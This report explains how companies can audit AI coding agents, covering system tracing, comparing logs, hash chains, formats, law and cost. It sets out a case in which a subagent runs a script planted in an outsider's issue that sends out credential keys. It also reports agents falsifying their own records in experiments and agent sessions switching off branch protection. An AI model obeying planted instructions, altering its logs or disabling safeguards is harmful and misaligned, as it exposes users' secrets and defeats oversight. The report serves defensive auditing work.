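To record file reads as well, a company has to trace programs at the operating system level. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a way to do this without modifying the agent, and to link the traffic between the agent and the model to the agent's effects on the machine.

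*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) explains why such links are uncertain. The agent's log contains a command, the operating system's log contains a process, and often only their names and timing connect the two. ExecWeave proposes a link only when exactly one process fits, and marks it as an inference. The link can still be wrong if the system missed the real process and a similar one was the only candidate left. The portable version checks for processes at intervals, so it can miss one that starts and ends between two checks.

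### At the services the agent calls

Logs kept by cloud providers, GitHub and other services can reveal the use of a stolen key, but they omit everything that stays on the laptop and often record only which account was used. In Zhao's case, the mail server delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log listed three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its log, or a person may have used the same account, and the mail server's record doesn't show which.

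The model provider's copy of the conversation is another outside record, and it could expose a doctored transcript. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls and found all of them identical to those in their own log.

| Place | What it sees | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Prompts, sessions, commands, approvals | What a script does after it starts | The developer and the agent |
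| Around the agent | Programs and connections; file reads, with system tracing | The instruction behind an action; some short-lived programs | Whoever administers the sandbox or machine |
| At the services | Use of accounts and keys | Local file reads; often, whether an agent or a person acted | The service |

### Comparing two records

Because each place misses something, a company learns most by comparing records from at least two of them. Dai and colleagues tested this with five coding agents. They logged the agents' model traffic and programs from outside the harness, then compared this log with the agents' own records. Events that appeared only in the outside log were omissions from the agent's record, while those that appeared only in the agent's record were inventions or alterations.

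In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations the researchers had planted and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. People who had only the agents' records did much worse. In a different set of records, each judged by a majority vote of three readers, they recognised 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. When the model requested several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted it for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This kind of fault affected 19 of its 28 runs in one set. The rejected calls never ran, but the record gave no sign that anything was missing.

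These runs lasted at most seven minutes, in a sandbox the researchers controlled. Ordinary laptops, where developers and agents run programs side by side, would be harder to monitor.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

Khan and Kumar K S protected their ledger with a hash chain, in which each fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry, h(i) is its fingerprint, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256.

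In a toy version with small numbers, the software turns each entry into a number. H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts at 0.

| i | Entry | Number | Calculation | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read issue 212 | 52 | 7 × 0 + 52 = 52 | 52 |
| 2 | Run `python3 check.py` | 17 | 7 × 52 + 17 = 381 | 81 |
| 3 | Edit `auth.ts` | 30 | 7 × 81 + 30 = 597 | 97 |

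Someone who wants to hide the script might replace entry 2 with `npm test`, which has the number 18. The fingerprint of entry 2 should then be 82, but the log shows 81. If the forger changes it to 82, the fingerprint of entry 3 should be 04, because 7 × 82 + 30 = 604, but the log still shows 97. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a mismatch, because the fingerprint of entry 3 should then be 94, not 97.

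But the forger can also recalculate every later fingerprint, which produces a chain that ends in 04 and is as consistent as the original. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. Without entry 3, the log ends at 81, and both remaining entries are correct.

To detect either change, the company needs a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the forger cannot reach. If another server has stored "entry 3: 97", the company can tell that a log ending in 04 or stopping at entry 2 has been altered.

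The toy function is easy to cheat because many different entries produce the same two digits. With SHA-256, nobody can in practice find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a working version for agents. Each fingerprint also covers a sequence number, and operators can copy the latest fingerprint to storage that does not allow changes. If the copies are five minutes apart, an intruder can still rewrite everything recorded since the last copy. The chain covers a digest of the sensitive content, so the company can delete the content later and the chain will still verify. If that content includes short passwords, the digest should be a keyed fingerprint, as for keys in transcripts.

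A hash chain protects only what the software wrote to the log. Dai and colleagues added one to the record of a coding agent called aider, then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified all 28 records. Zhao therefore separates integrity (nobody has changed the entries) from completeness (no entry is missing). A hash chain helps with integrity, but to check completeness, someone has to compare the log with a record that the agent did not write.

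### A stolen key, traced through the record

Suppose a company had all these records when it noticed on April 15 that someone was abusing its cloud key. It had stored them on a separate server for a year, with copies of the latest fingerprints elsewhere. As before, the developer's account had access to 23 credentials, three of them in the project's `.env` file. A search for the key's fingerprint would lead to a session on March 1.

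| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 10:02:11 | Hook | R. Lee asks session 41 to fix the bug in issue 212 |
| 10:02:40 | Hook | Session 41 starts subagent 41-b, which reads the issue, written by an outsider |
| 10:03:20 | Hook | 41-b downloads `check.py`, a "diagnostic script" that the issue links to |
| 10:03:58 | Hook | 41-b runs `python3 check.py`; a standing rule for Python commands allows it |
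| 10:03:58 | Operating system | Python process 5120 opens `.env` |
| 10:03:59 | Network log | Process 5120 sends 1,840 bytes to `files.example.net` |
| 10:09:20 | Hook | Session 41 edits `auth.ts`, which becomes commit `7f3a` |
| April 10, 02:14:00 | Cloud provider | A stranger uses the key for the first time |

The record answers the five questions as follows:

1. *Did the agent read the key?* A script that the agent ran opened the file containing it. The hook log alone would show only `python3 check.py`.
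2. *Which session read it?* Subagent 41-b, which session 41 had started while working for R. Lee.
3. *Where did the key go?* Probably to `files.example.net`. The connection was encrypted, so the log does not prove that the key was among the 1,840 bytes, but so little data cannot have been the whole codebase. The script's output contained no key, so this command did not send one to the model provider.
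4. *Who authorised the action?* A standing rule allowed the script to run, and nobody approved the upload. R. Lee had asked only for a bug fix. The order of events suggests that the author of the issue planted the script.
5. *What else was reachable?* All 23 credentials, but the script opened only the file with three of them. The company can therefore replace just those three.

The answers depend on linking process 5120 to the agent's command. That link is strong here because no other Python program started in those seconds. If several had, the investigator could not be sure which one the agent had started. The answer to the fifth question also requires a complete log for those minutes. If the operating system had reported lost events, the company would need to replace all 23 credentials.

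Each log records something the others lack. Without the operating system's log, the company could not limit the replacement to three keys. Without the network log, it would not know the destination, which it can now search for on every other laptop. Without the hook log, it would not know about issue 212, and another developer's agent might run the same script the next day.

### What to show the developer

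R. Lee could have stopped the theft on March 1 if a line under the closing summary had said that `check.py` had opened `.env` and sent data to an unfamiliar server. The stranger did not use the key until 40 days later. But developers would soon ignore too many warnings, as they do permission prompts. A sensible display would be limited to a few kinds of event:

- The agent, or a script it started, opened a file that contains credentials.
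- The session sent data to a destination that the project had not used before.
- The agent changed a safeguard, such as a permission rule, a logging setting or branch protection.
- The agent did something that is hard to undo and did not mention it in its summary.

Even this list needs adjustment, because many programs open their `.env` file every time they start, and the developer would see the same line after each test run. The company should mark such reads as expected for particular programs and show only the others.

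The remaining fields, including full commands, outputs, versions and routine approvals, can stay in storage until someone needs them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that one view cannot serve everyone. A developer needs the details of a run, an auditor needs the permissions and policies in force, and a person whose data the agent changed needs to know about that action and how to have it corrected. They recommend separate views that share an identifier for each action, so that all of them link to the same record.

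### How this compares with "Auditable Agents"

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the most developed academic proposal, lists five conditions for an audit. The record must show what the agent did, cover each phase of its work, let someone check whether the agent followed a rule, identify who was responsible, and resist alteration. The paper grades resistance to alteration from 0 to 3: 0 for an ordinary editable file, 1 for a log that only accepts additions, 2 for a hash chain, and 3 for signed entries.

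Their most useful idea is that some rules are undecidable from a given record. For example, a company may require a person to approve every production change. If the log has no field for that person's decision, nobody can tell from the log whether the company followed the rule, however many events it contains. This was the case for the 71 merges at Bashi AI.

The proposal doesn't require records to be retained, so a record could meet all five conditions on March 1 and be gone by March 31. The proposal also treats readability as part of having enough detail, but the experiments with full traces show that people can have every detail and still miss an error. Retention and readability therefore need separate tests.

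Nian and colleagues also present evidence that current agents are hard to audit. Their scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. They acknowledge that these are security weaknesses and only an indirect sign of poor records. The count may also include many false alarms. In their scan of another project, OpenClaw, a later version of the same tool produced 680 findings and automatically classified 615 of them as likely false alarms. The researchers developed all the tools behind their evidence and have not yet fully audited a real system.

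### Open formats

A company that collects records from several agents and services needs a common format. OpenTelemetry, which Claude Code and Codex already support, describes work as nested spans, each covering an operation such as a model call or a tool call. Wong and Chen point out that a span can carry almost any detail, so the format itself does not limit what can be recorded. But the application writes the spans, so they are not independent proof that a file read or an upload took place.

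The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) covers security events. In OpenShell's version, a network record has fields for the time, program, destination, decision and policy rule. A company can use OCSF and OpenTelemetry together. NVIDIA's *Observability Overview* explains that OpenShell can send its OCSF events through OpenTelemetry. It can also forward the agent's spans with the sandbox's identifier attached, so an investigator can match them to the events. Both options are off by default.

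Newer drafts deal with agents directly. A September 2026 working-group draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, calls for tamper-evident audit records and lists seven minimum fields. According to Zhao, these fields include the requested action but not decisive details such as an email's recipient. A log that met this minimum could record an upload without its destination. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) mentions another IETF draft, for an agent audit format with a SHA-256 hash chain and optional signatures. A company should check any of these formats against its own list of fields before adopting it.

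### Does the EU AI Act require these logs?

The EU AI Act's logging requirement probably doesn't apply to most coding agents. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Zhao notes that whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. The uses listed in Annex III include hiring, education and law enforcement, but not software development as such.

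If a coding agent helps to build software that ranks job applicants, the finished software may have to keep logs. The agent does not become high-risk merely because it wrote some of the code, but it could if it became part of the system, for example by adjusting the ranking while the software was in use.

In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and until August 2, 2028, for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

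*Agent Flight Recorder* notes that Article 12, even where it applies, does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering, and Zhao adds that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

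### Cost and volume

How much logging slows an agent depends on where a company records. Nian and colleagues tested a program that checks and logs each tool call before it runs. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about 2.5 seconds over a session with 300 calls.

Observing the whole machine can slow jobs down far more. With ExecWeave's portable collector, three test jobs took between 62% and 409% longer at the median, which would stretch a one-minute job to between about 1.6 and 5.1 minutes. Few developers would accept that for everyday work. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) also warns that broad monitoring of programs' requests to the operating system produces large logs and loses many events. A company should therefore watch a narrow set of events, such as programs starting, connections opening and reads of known credential files.

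The basic fields take little storage. If 100 developers each run ten sessions a day with 59 actions per session, the median in the study of closing summaries, a company storing one kilobyte per action would add 59 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes over 250 working days. Full outputs take much more space, and most leaked keys turn up in them, so the company has two reasons to delete them sooner.

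### Should prevention come first?

A log doesn't stop a theft, so a company might prefer to spend its money on keeping agents away from keys. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) makes a version of this argument, describing three developers who had turned off approval prompts on machines with access to production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables there, but this did no harm because the tables were temporary and the deletions were part of the work. Still, nothing would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table the next day. Read-only access by default would have removed that danger, which better logs could not have done.

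The argument is right to put limiting access before logging it. If an agent does not need a production key, removing the key protects the company more than recording each time the agent reads it. The researchers work for Bluebear Security, but their advice follows the long-established principle of giving each user only the access a task requires.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that a company can mistake being able to watch an agent for being able to correct it. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Monitoring was clearly visible in 37 of them, a way to recover from a wrong action in only two, and a way for people to challenge a wrong action in only one.

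Yet prevention also depends on records. Salomon and colleagues knew the deletions were harmless because they could check the agents' settings, session data and database logs. At Bashi AI, the transcripts showed that agent sessions had switched off branch protection, a preventive measure.

The two also require much of the same work. Software that blocks an action has to examine it first and can record its decision at the same time, as OpenShell and Docker's sandboxes do. A company with a small budget could start by removing unnecessary credentials, then keep its existing logs for longer and send copies off the laptop. It could reserve detailed system tracing for the machines where agents still need access to valuable keys.
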